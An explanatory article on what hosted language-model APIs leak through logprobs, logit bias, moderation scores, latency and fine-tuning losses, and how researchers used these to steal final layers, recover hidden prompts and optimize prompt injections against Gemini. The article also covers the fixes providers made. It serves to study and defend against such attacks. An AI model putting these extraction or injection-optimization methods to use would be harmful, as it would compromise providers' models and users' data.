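# What Hosted AI Models Reveal Through Their Interfaces, and How Attackers Use It to Optimize Inputs

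## What does a hosted model send back, and when does a reply become an optimization oracle?

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, and customers rent access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their large language models this way. The provider keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and outsiders reach the model only through an interface called an API. They send an input and get a reply, and each such exchange is a query.

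A chat window shows a model's reply as plain text, but developers receive a structured record that contains the text and other fields. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, gives an example in which the request is to say hello in one sentence and the answer is seven words long. The record also includes the model's name, the reason it stopped, a count of 19 tokens (units of text) in and 10 out, and fields for a refusal and for token probabilities, both empty here. These fields have ordinary uses, but someone who wants the model to misbehave can also change the input slightly, send it again, and check whether any of them changed.

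### The path of a request

*Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes what the serving software does with a request. A front end joins the conversation into one string, with markers showing who wrote each message. It then cuts the string into tokens, pieces of text that each have a number in the model's fixed vocabulary. A token is often a word or part of a word, and the cuts depend on the surrounding text. For example, if a text ends in "pipe" and the user adds "line", the last token can become "pipeline". The model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then produces its answer one token at a time.

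For each new token the model computes a logit for every entry in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any number, positive or negative. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and the text so far was "The cat sat on the":

| Next token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Logprob |
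| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mat | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | −0.41 |
| sofa | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | −1.41 |
| roof | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | −2.41 |

The last column holds the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and any less likely token has a negative one. Developers like logarithms here because the logprob of a sentence is the sum of the logprobs of its tokens. The gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits, which are 1 in each case above. The conversion loses the logits' overall level, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have given exactly the same probabilities.

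OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, includes a real example much like the toy one, in which a model sorts news headlines into categories. Given a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model assigns "Art" a logprob of −0.028 (97.23%) and "Sports" a logprob of −4.278 (1.39%). A developer could accept the confident answers automatically and send the doubtful ones to a person. OpenAI cautions that logprobs measure how certain the model is, and that high-confidence answers can still be wrong.

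Next, the software draws a token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI lets customers adjust the draw with a temperature setting, which makes the choice more or less random, and a logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the software adds to a chosen token's logit before the draw. At the extremes, the bias bans or forces the token. On request, the interface also returns the logprob of every token in the answer and up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position, up from five in the 2023 guide. Some models, particularly the newer reasoning models, don't support every option.

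The text then has to get past the guardrails, separate filters that check inputs or outputs and can block them. So "refusal" covers several different events. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three:

- A classifier can cut an answer off while it is still streaming out. The record then gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, with a policy category and a one-sentence explanation.
- An input that fails the interface's validation checks gets an error code.
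- The model itself can decline in ordinary prose, which arrives like any other answer.

Finally, users can measure how long a hosted model takes to reply, even if the provider publishes nothing about it. Anthropic's *Reducing latency* defines latency as the time a model takes to process a prompt and generate an output. Zhang and Cao divide the wait for the first token into front-end processing, time in the queue, and prefill. Each later token adds more time, and Microsoft notes that a generated token generally adds far more delay than a prompt token. Serving software also saves its work on the earlier part of a conversation, so the reply starts sooner when a request repeats that text. In one of Zhang and Cao's tests, the server had already processed 100,000 tokens of context, and the first token arrived after 145 milliseconds. Splitting the text into tokens took about two thirds of that time.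 A single delay therefore combines the effects of several steps, which are hard to separate from outside.

Two more outputs come from services outside the main path. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and report the training loss along the way. Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss function, according to the taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. For language models, the loss is usually the average logprob of the desired tokens with the minus sign removed. If the customer's example continues "The cat sat on the" with "sofa", the loss on that token is 1.41. If training raises the probability of "sofa" to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. Training loss is therefore similar to a logprob, but it measures text the customer supplied instead of text the model wrote.

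An embedding service takes a passage and returns a long list of numbers instead of text, with similar passages getting similar lists. Developers usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them as vectors and reaches 1 when they point the same way. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that representing an entire passage with one list blurs the contribution of individual words.

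### Warmer, colder, found

In security and cryptography, an oracle is a system that an attacker can query to learn about something its owner wants to keep hidden. An optimization oracle is one whose replies show the attacker which of two inputs comes closer to a goal.

The children's game of hunting for a hidden thimble shows why this matters. Suppose the thimble is in one of 1,000 boxes in a row. If the hider says only "found" or "not found", the searcher opens about 500 boxes on average, because each "not found" rules out a single box. If the hider says "warmer" or "colder" after each move, a well-chosen move can rule out about half of the remaining boxes, so the searcher needs only ten replies or a few more.

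Both hiders choose between just two replies, so the amount of detail in the reply can't be the whole explanation. The searcher could have predicted "not found", so they learn little from it. The first "found or not found" reply carries about 0.01 bits on average, while a "warmer or colder" reply can carry a full bit. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) applies this measure to language models. It treats everything the attacker can observe in a reply (the answer, the logits, the model's visible reasoning) as one signal, and measures how many bits that signal reveals per query about what the attacker wants to know.

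Optimization theory already distinguishes oracles by what they return. *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2021) defines a value oracle, which returns the height of a function at a chosen point, a noisy-value oracle, which adds random error to that height, and a comparator oracle, which returns only which of two points is lower. The paper proves that comparisons alone are enough to get near the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped function, using a number of queries that grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of dimensions. The proof doesn't transfer to prompts, because text changes in discrete steps and there is no reason to expect a single bowl. But it does show that a search can succeed without numerical values if the replies rank one attempt above another.

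Such a search also has legitimate uses. One case Karabag and colleagues consider is a person who can't put a number on how much they like something but can say which of two things they prefer. *ComPO* (2025) uses comparison oracles to align language models with human preferences, and describes these oracles as weaker than ones that return values.

The useful distinction for hosted models is between a score oracle, which returns a graded number such as a probability or a loss, and a decision oracle, which returns only a verdict such as blocked or allowed. An attacker with a score oracle can compare the scores for two inputs to tell which is closer to the goal, as long as the score is related to that goal. A prompt's token count, for example, doesn't show how close the prompt came to passing a filter.

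A decision oracle returns only the verdict, so two blocked inputs look the same. This slows the attacker's search but doesn't end it, because the verdict still separates blocked inputs from allowed ones and becomes informative again near the boundary where it flips. Researchers learned this on image classifiers. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put attacks that use only the model's final decision in a separate category because real products rarely returned scores, and it criticized the term "oracle" for leaving open what information the attacker receives. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, still sorts attacks into score-based and decision-based. NIST calls the decision-only setting more restrictive, but reports that recent techniques for attacking classifiers from outside typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

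Some replies contain both a score and a decision about the same content. In Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a safety rating can include a numeric probability of harm, a numeric severity, and a yes-or-no field for whether the rating led to a block. The moderation results in OpenAI's *Chat* pair a score for each category of content with a yes-or-no "flagged". Developers can use the scores to set their own cut-offs, which may differ between a forum for nurses and a homework app. An attacker can also use them to tell whether a change to a blocked input brought it closer to passing the filter.

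### What attackers are after

Optimization oracles get their name because attackers use them to improve adversarial inputs. For a classifier, an adversarial input is one altered, often only slightly, so that the model puts it in the wrong class. For a language model, it is usually a prompt that gets an answer the provider meant to prevent. NIST traces the problem to theoretical work in 1988 and work on spam filters in 2004. It is less clear how often attackers outside the laboratory use optimization. In one case NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization.

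Other attackers want to learn the model's weights, size or design, as do honest outsiders. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how long models took to return the first token of a reply to prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, another 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds to the wait at 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Epoch AI concluded that the two companies had made very different choices about how their models process long texts, which neither company's price list spells out. The timings for a second Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, were much noisier and less conclusive. Text can also leak facts about a model. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that the choice of tokens alone can expose logits that an interface withholds.

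Attackers' third target is other people's data. They use membership inference to try to learn whether a particular record was in the training data, and data extraction to try to recover the record itself. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy, reviews both. One method it covers identifies likely training texts from the probabilities of their least likely tokens. Earlier work on extraction recovered training text word for word, including personal information.

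These aims call for different defences, but attackers often use the same output for them. An attacker can use logprobs to search for a better prompt, learn something about the model's last layer, or find some evidence that a passage was in the training data. What follows is mainly about the search for better inputs, and it covers facts about the model and other people's data where attackers can get them from the same output.

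The table sorts the outputs by what a customer receives. Whether a given score helps an attacker still depends on the goal.

| Output | Honest use | Score or decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer text | The product itself | Neither on its own; a decision if the reader checks only whether the model complied |
| Logprobs | Setting confidence thresholds, autocomplete, spotting doubtful answers (OpenAI, Google Cloud) | Score |
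| Training loss | Checking whether fine-tuning is working | Score |
| Embedding | Searching and grouping texts by meaning | Score, once the user compares two embeddings |
| Safety or moderation ratings | Choosing a cut-off that suits the application | Score, often with a decision beside it |
| Refusal in the model's own words | Telling the user that the model won't help | Decision |
| Guardrail stop or block | Showing a suitable message, or retrying on another model (Anthropic) | Decision, sometimes with a category or reason |
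| Input error code | Finding and fixing a faulty request | Decision |
| Token counts, including cached tokens | Billing and cost control | Score, though seldom one that tracks an attacker's goal |
| Latency | Choosing a model and planning capacity | Score, with a lot of noise |

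## What do token probabilities reveal?

A logprob can change while the text stays the same, so it works as a graded score. In the three-word model above, "mat" was the most likely token and "roof" had a probability of 9%. Suppose a slight rewording of the prompt raises "roof" to 12%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer is "mat" both times. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it would take roughly 1,600 answers to each version of the prompt to tell 9% from 12% by the usual statistical standards. With logprobs, one query per version is enough, because the logprob of "roof" rises from −2.41 to −2.12.

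Token probabilities reveal more than the generated text does, especially about rare tokens. If a token's probability doubles from one in a million to two in a million, its logprob rises by 0.69, as it does for any doubling, but someone reading only the text would almost never see the token. An attacker can observe this change only if the interface shows that token's logprob, and most interfaces list logprobs for only the few most likely tokens. Hayase and colleagues used token probabilities in 2024 to guide a search for adversarial prompts.

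Probabilities can also contain facts that the answer leaves out. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) gave three open models computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was in the picture, then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the scene from the logits used to generate that word.

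Classifiers given only the logits for "yes" and "no" identified the object's colour 14% of the time, against 12% for guessing among the eight colours. With the top 30 to 40 logits, they were right 60% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. To imitate a commercial interface, the researchers then hid all but the top 20 logits for each query, and accuracy fell to between 30% and 56%. Some of the questions had named the colour, but the classifiers also predicted properties that the question didn't mention with above-chance accuracy. For most facts about the other objects in the scene, accuracy with 20 logits was close to chance. The imitation isn't exact, because commercial interfaces return logprobs, which lack the logits' overall level.

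### Five tokens and two numbers

Probabilities also reveal things about the model itself because of how it computes its logits. Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of usually a few thousand numbers, called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the hidden size. The final layer holds an equally long row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching weight and adds up the products.

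The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. All 32,000 logits come from those few thousand numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two, and that prompts A, B and C produce the hidden vectors (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1).

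| Token | Weights | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mat | 2, 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| sofa | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| roof | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| bed | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| moon | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For "mat" and prompt A, the sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The column for C is the column for A plus the column for B. Any fourth prompt would also give a mixture of columns A and B, such as three times A minus B. Each column is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. An outsider who sees only the logits can find the hidden size by counting the columns that aren't mixtures of earlier ones. Here there are two, so the hidden size is two.

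Interfaces return logprobs instead of logits, which can add one dimension to the count. To make the probabilities add up to 1, the software subtracts a single number from every logit in a column: 3.52 for A, 4.35 for B and 7.07 for C. Since 3.52 and 4.35 add up to 7.87 rather than 7.07, each of the five logprobs for C differs by 0.80 from the sum of those for A and B. A column of five equal numbers makes up the difference, so the logprobs can fill three dimensions where the logits filled two. Subtracting each column's average removes the extra dimension.

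In real models, rounding errors push every column slightly off the plane. Researchers therefore rank the independent directions by how much the columns vary along each, and look for a sudden drop. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models whose hidden sizes were already public. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, the researchers found 757 instead of 768, and showed that the model effectively uses only 757 directions at its default precision.

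The columns also reveal the final layer's weights, but not exactly. If every weight in the table doubled and every hidden number halved, the logits would stay the same, and many other combined changes to the weights and hidden numbers also cancel out. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the usual designs, no one can determine the exact weights from the outputs alone. They use "stealing" the layer to mean recovering its weights up to a change of this kind.

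### Measuring OpenAI's models

Two groups applied this to OpenAI's commercial models at about the same time. The interface returned logprobs for only the top five tokens, so neither group could read a full column directly. But it also let users add a bias to a token's logit, and at the time the returned logprobs reflected that bias, so the researchers could move other tokens into the top five.

Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had OpenAI's permission to test five models that were available on January 1, 2024. For Ada and Babbage, two older GPT-3 models, they found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed, and recovered each model's final layer. They reported a total cost of under $20. They also found the exact hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those sizes and asked the researchers not to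 publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers of these two models would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but they didn't attempt it, and they deleted the data they had collected.

The final layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the earlier parts of the network aren't simple multiplications. They were more concerned about the precedent of such a precise attack working on commercial products, since earlier ones had worked only on small networks under unrealistic conditions.

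Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently reached a similar result. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a version of GPT-3.5-turbo and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. They estimated the model's width at 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two, and about 500 faulty replies could explain the extra directions. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, though GPT-3.5-turbo could have many more if it used only some of them for each token. The estimate of 4,096 is an informed guess, and the number OpenAI has confirmed is the unpublished one that Carlini and colleagues found.

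The two groups also drew different lessons. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and reported it to the companies. Finlayson and colleagues thought that providers might do better to leave it open, because customers could use it to check what they are buying. Two models almost never share the same plane, so the plane works as a signature. They set out how a customer could read changes in it:

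- If neither the logits nor the plane changes, the provider hasn't updated the model.
- If the logits change but the plane doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.
- If the plane changes too, the provider has retrained the final layer. A change confined to a few directions suggests a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning called LoRA.

The signature could also expose a company that resells an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could avoid detection with a little extra training. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a competitor gains very little from knowing the hidden size, since it doesn't help them build a better model. That seems right for the hidden size alone. Carlini and colleagues worry about what later attackers might do with the layer, but neither paper tests that.

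*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a second signature, which takes the form of an ellipse. It proposes using this signature to identify which model produced an output, even if the provider never meant to sign it. The check needs logprobs, which few commercial models returned by 2025.

### The number format behind the logits

The BF16 format stores each number in 16 bits instead of the 32 used by FP32. This halves the memory but leaves wider gaps between the values it can represent, about 0.008 near 1. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same number from every logit, so the differences between them stay the same. If a model's logits were all multiples of 0.25, for example, the differences between its logprobs would be too.

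In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues used this to identify the format by searching for a shift that would put the logprobs back onto the values that a given format allows. The 20 logprobs from a single query were enough to tell four common formats apart reliably. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared to use FP32 for their logits, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, and Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32.

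The format of the logits is a minor secret, because they are the last thing the model computes and the rest of it may use other formats. Still, providers rarely announce which formats they use, and a customer could use the same measurement to notice if a provider quietly switched to one that is cheaper to run.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Companies that build on a hosted model usually put their own instructions, called a system message, before the user's message. Users don't see the system message, but it affects every probability that follows, so in principle someone could reconstruct it from those probabilities, a technique researchers call inversion.

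Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a model to reconstruct an instruction from the probabilities behind another model's answer. They collected training data by running two million instructions through an open model and recording the probabilities for each answer. Earlier work had used only the probabilities for the answer's first token, because the full lists are so large. Nazir and colleagues used the lists' low-dimensional structure to compress them. They estimated that a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would need about 4,600 values per token instead of 100,277, with no loss of information. This compression let them use the probabilities for up to 64 tokens of the answer.

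The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered word for word. The target in the first three rows is Llama 2 Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

| Target and type of prompt | Best earlier method | Nazir and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat, prompts like those in training | 23% | 51% |
| Llama 2 Chat, programming requests | 17% | 60% |
| Llama 2 Chat, conversations from an Anthropic dataset | 7% | 13% |
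| Llama 3 Instruct, prompts like those in training | – | 33% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, programming requests | – | 22% |

Longer answers made prompts easier to recover because models tend to echo their prompts. A word from the prompt often became recoverable only after the answer had mentioned it or something close to it. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's prompts were harder to recover because its later training was more thorough.

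The results for actual system messages are much weaker. Nazir and colleagues scored each guess from 0 to 100 by its token overlap with the original. On one collection, their method scored 38, against 25 for a method that reads only the text of the answers. On another, taken from custom versions of ChatGPT, it scored 34 against 32, a difference within the margin of error. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. Guesses at that level may convey what the instructions are about, but they are far from exact copies.

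The text-only method, which had the previous best result on programming requests (17% in the table), needs no probabilities. It also transferred much better to a model it hadn't seen in training. Withholding logprobs therefore makes hidden prompts harder to recover, at least for user prompts on open models like these, but a company that puts a password in its system message can't rely on that to protect it. Nazir and colleagues also warn against relying on the model's training or the cost of the attack to protect sensitive prompts.

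### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini's team described the disclosure in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had devised the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial interfaces. That December they notified every affected service they knew of. Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited customers' ability to combine logit bias with logprobs in one query. Anthropic did not need to change its interface because it had never offered a logit bias.

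At OpenAI, the bias still affected which token the software drew, but no longer affected the top logprobs it returned. Some developers found out when their programs stopped working. One had used the bias to make the list show only the tokens they cared about, and asked for a workaround in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Another reported in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that the list had grown from five tokens to 20. OpenAI still offers the bias on some models.

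OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023. Until then, customers could combine two options to get logprobs for their own prompt as well as for the answer. Afterwards, they could use either option but not both together.

The March 2024 change was meant to protect the final layer, but it also affected anyone using logprobs as a score. They had been able to get a score for almost any token by biasing it upwards, but after the change they could get one only for tokens that were already in the top 20 without a bias. The scores in that list were as exact as before, and there were four times as many of them.

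### Weighing the fixes

Removing the logit bias altogether is the most thorough option that keeps logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no known method could recover a model's full outputs without the bias, and Nazir and colleagues say removing it would block their attack. But developers also use the bias to ban unwanted words and restrict answers to a fixed set of options, and researchers have used it to imitate fine-tuning without retraining the model.

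Separating the two features, as OpenAI and Google did, preserves most of those uses and makes the attack more expensive. The attack remains possible because the chosen token alone still shows which biased logit was highest. Carlini and colleagues needed about four queries per logit without logprobs, versus one query per four logits with both features. They put the overall increase in cost at about tenfold. Finlayson and colleagues, assuming a less efficient method, estimated that finding the plane of a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would cost $16,384 instead of $512.

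Finlayson and colleagues also point out that cost protects a provider only until one person pays for the expensive step, finding the plane, and publishes the result. Everyone else can then reconstruct a full set of probabilities from a few thousand values instead of 100,000. The provider can restore the protection by retraining the final layer, which changes the plane and makes the published result useless.

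An interface that accepts a logit bias can reveal the overall level of a model's logits, even if it returns no logprobs. Logprobs don't reveal this level because they depend only on the gaps between logits. For example, logits of 30 and 28 give exactly the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875. But computers round when they add a bias to a logit, and they round more coarsely above 32 than below it. Chen and Gong showed that this rounding can change which token is chosen, and that under the right conditions at most 52 queries are enough to recover two logits exactly, including their level. A version of the method worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three popular serving programs, though only with one small open model. They also found that the software can prevent this leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before it adds the bias. In their tests, this removed every trace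 of the level without changing the chosen tokens, but it doesn't hide the gaps between logits.

Adding noise has a more direct drawback, since enough noise to stop the attack could make the logprobs less useful. The noise would also have to be the same whenever a customer repeats a query, or averaging would remove most of it. The average of 100 replies with fresh noise has only a tenth of the error of a single reply. Carlini and colleagues tested repeatable noise and found that it made their copy of the layer less accurate, but they describe the experiments as preliminary.

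How much the noise would hurt honest users depends on how they use the probabilities. Hiding the change in "roof" from 9% to 12% would require noise of about 0.3 in the logits. A shift of that size in one logit would lower the 97% confidence in the tennis headline's category to 96%, which hardly matters. It would also turn an even split between two answers into 57% to 43%, which might matter to a developer who sends doubtful cases to a person.

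A provider can round the model's weights or the logprobs it returns. Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and recovered the same hidden size with the same number of queries. Rounding the logprobs would hide small improvements from anyone using them as a score, until a change was big enough to reach the next rounded value. It would be less reliable at hiding the number format, because the gaps between BF16 values grow with the size of the number. The gaps are about 0.008 near 1 but 0.125 between 16 and 32, so rounding to two decimal places would obscure the smaller gaps and leave the larger ones easy to see.

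The most extreme form of rounding is to return only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, without any values. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that even this order can leak an approximation of the final layer. Tokens whose logits rise and fall together also move up and down the ranking together, and over thousands of rankings this reveals the plane on which the logits lie. They tested this on Pythia 70M, a small open model. Their estimate improved as they collected more rankings but never became precise enough to pass for the original.

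This finding weakens a 2024 proposal by Carlini and colleagues to replace the logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would have stopped their attack while keeping one of the feature's main uses. The 2026 paper notes that a ban list implicitly exposes the ranking, and it recommends keeping the list short. For Pythia 70M, the interface had to rank about 16,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens before the stolen layer matched the original better than a closely related model's layer did. A list of 20 is far too short for that, although 20 logits were enough for the Apple researchers to guess colours from a one-word answer.

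## What does the training loss reported by fine-tuning services reveal?

OpenAI returns logprobs only for the 20 most likely tokens, but fine-tuning services report a training loss for whatever text the customer supplied, even if its tokens fall outside the top 20.

The customer uploads example inputs paired with the desired outputs, and the provider trains a customized version of the model on its own computers. The provider keeps the new weights, and the customer queries the new version as before. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) recommends the service for controlling the structure and tone of answers or teaching a model complex instructions for a particular field, and says a few dozen examples can be enough for strong results. Fine-tuning can also save money, since prompts no longer have to include instructions the model has learned. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that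 the job site Indeed cut its prompts by 80% this way and went from sending job seekers under one million messages a month to sending about 20 million.

According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can set, among other things, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. While the job runs, the service charts the training loss at each step and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. It can chart the same figures for a validation set, which contains examples the customer keeps out of the training.

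Developers need the charts to tell whether a model is learning or memorizing. Suppose the training loss is 1.4 after the first pass, 0.9 after the second and 0.3 after the third, while the validation loss is 1.4, 1.0 and 1.3. During the third pass the model got better at reproducing its training examples and worse at handling new ones, a problem called overfitting. The developer could keep the version from the second pass, or start again with a lower learning rate, as Google Cloud suggests. Without the losses, they would have to test each version separately, and a bad result wouldn't show whether the model had trained for too long or not long enough.

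### A logprob under another name

The usual loss for language models is the cross-entropy, which compares two lists of probabilities. One list, *q*, holds the probabilities the model should have given each token, and the other, *p*, holds the ones it did give:

*H*(*q*, *p*) = −Σ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary.

In fine-tuning, *q* is 1 for the token in the customer's example and 0 for all the others, so every term but one disappears, leaving the negative logprob of that token. With the earlier probabilities for "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and "sofa" as the desired word, the loss is

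−(0 × log 0.665 + 1 × log 0.245 + 0 × log 0.090) = −log 0.245 = 1.41.

For a desired output *y* of *m* tokens after an input *x*, the losses add up:

*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)] = −log *p*(*y* | *x*).

If the second token in the example is a full stop, and the model gives it a probability of 80%, it adds 0.22 to the loss, for a total of 1.63. That total corresponds to a probability of 19.6% for the whole output (24.5% times 80%). Some software divides the total by the number of tokens, but for a fixed output this doesn't change which of two inputs has the lower loss.

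A provider can therefore remove every logprob from its ordinary interface and still return the same information through the training loss its fine-tuning service reports. If an attacker supplies the answer they want as the desired output, the loss measures how likely the model is to write it, even if that is very unlikely.

In practice, the reported loss only approximately matches the original model's loss. Training changes the weights, so a loss from late in a job describes the customized model rather than the one everybody else uses. Providers also don't publish exactly how they calculate the figure. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found that the losses Google reported for its Gemini models were noisy, but still informative enough to guide a search for adversarial prompts.

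### Tests on Gemini

The researchers, from the University of California San Diego and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read on another person's behalf, such as a web page or an email. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the model might follow an instruction in the email to forward their messages to a stranger.

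The researchers took 40 hand-written injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta, and used the losses to strengthen them. A second model judged the answers under stricter rules than the original benchmark's. For example, an attack on a question about populations succeeded if Gemini gave the false total of one hundred without comment, but failed if Gemini remarked that the question was a bit of a trick, because a real user would then notice the attack. The researchers repeated the procedure with random numbers in place of the losses.

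| Target | Original injections | With random numbers | With the reported losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The attack using the losses roughly doubled the success rate, but the middle column shows that the losses account for only a little over half of the improvement, about 21 percentage points on each model. That is only eight or nine of the 40 injections, although the gap was larger than the variation between repeated scoring runs. Some of the remaining improvement probably comes from the scoring. Labunets and colleagues counted the best result from all their attempts at each injection, so even random changes had many chances to help. They were surprised by how well the random version did, and suggest that random changes may themselves be effective against Gemini.

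Success also depended on the task. Attempts to send users to a fake password-reset page worked about 10% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers attributed these low rates to Google's safety training. False claims about what a piece of code would do succeeded 40% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 80% on 1.0 Pro.

Injections developed on one model often worked on others. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, those developed on 1.5 Flash succeeded 89% of the time and those made with random numbers succeeded 85.5% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the loss helped against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

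These rates are much higher than the 0% to 9% Google reported for an automated attack on Gemini 1.5, which used internal access and 15 million queries. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Google sought a single text that would work in many situations and leak sensitive information, whereas Labunets and colleagues treated each injection separately. The academic attack cost under $10 in total because Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, but it was slow, taking about 15 hours per injection on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

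### Google's fix

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on November 18, 2024. When the press reported it the following March, Google said only that defending against such attacks was "an ongoing priority", according to Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025). In early April 2025, Google changed the service to rule out very small learning rates and require a batch size of at least four.

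Google's first change set a minimum learning rate, although the company described it as "capping" the rate. Every training job therefore has to change the model appreciably, which makes the losses a poorer guide to the original model.

A batch is the group of examples that the model processes before each update of its weights, and the service reports one loss per batch. With a batch size of one, that number belongs to a single example. With four, it is an average:

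| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Reported average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First job | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Example 1 improves | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Example 1 improves, example 4 gets worse | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

In the second row, the loss on example 1 falls by 0.4, but the average falls by only 0.1. If the reported figure also varies by 0.1 for unrelated reasons, the improvement is hard to see. In the third row, the loss on example 1 again falls by 0.4, but the average doesn't change. Someone who sees only the last column can't tell which example changed, or whether any of them did.

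Google said that attackers could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs, but it gave no measurements. An average of four losses still depends on each one, so batching is better seen as weakening the score than as removing it.

The larger batches have little downside for an ordinary developer. With 100 examples, the smallest dataset that Google Cloud recommends, batches of four still give 25 loss readings per pass through the data, and averaging over each batch makes the overall trend easier to follow. However, the developer can no longer see the loss on each example, which can help to find mislabelled ones.

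The floor on the learning rate is a more serious restriction. Labunets and colleagues point out that datasets of different sizes call for different rates, and that low rates often make training more stable. They doubt that restricting users' settings can work as a general solution, because honest developers need the same control as attackers. They don't measure how much a floor would hinder developers, which depends on how high it is. A floor just above the rates that leave a model unchanged would inconvenience hardly anyone, because nobody can usefully train a model at those rates. A higher floor gives more protection but excludes some rates that developers use.

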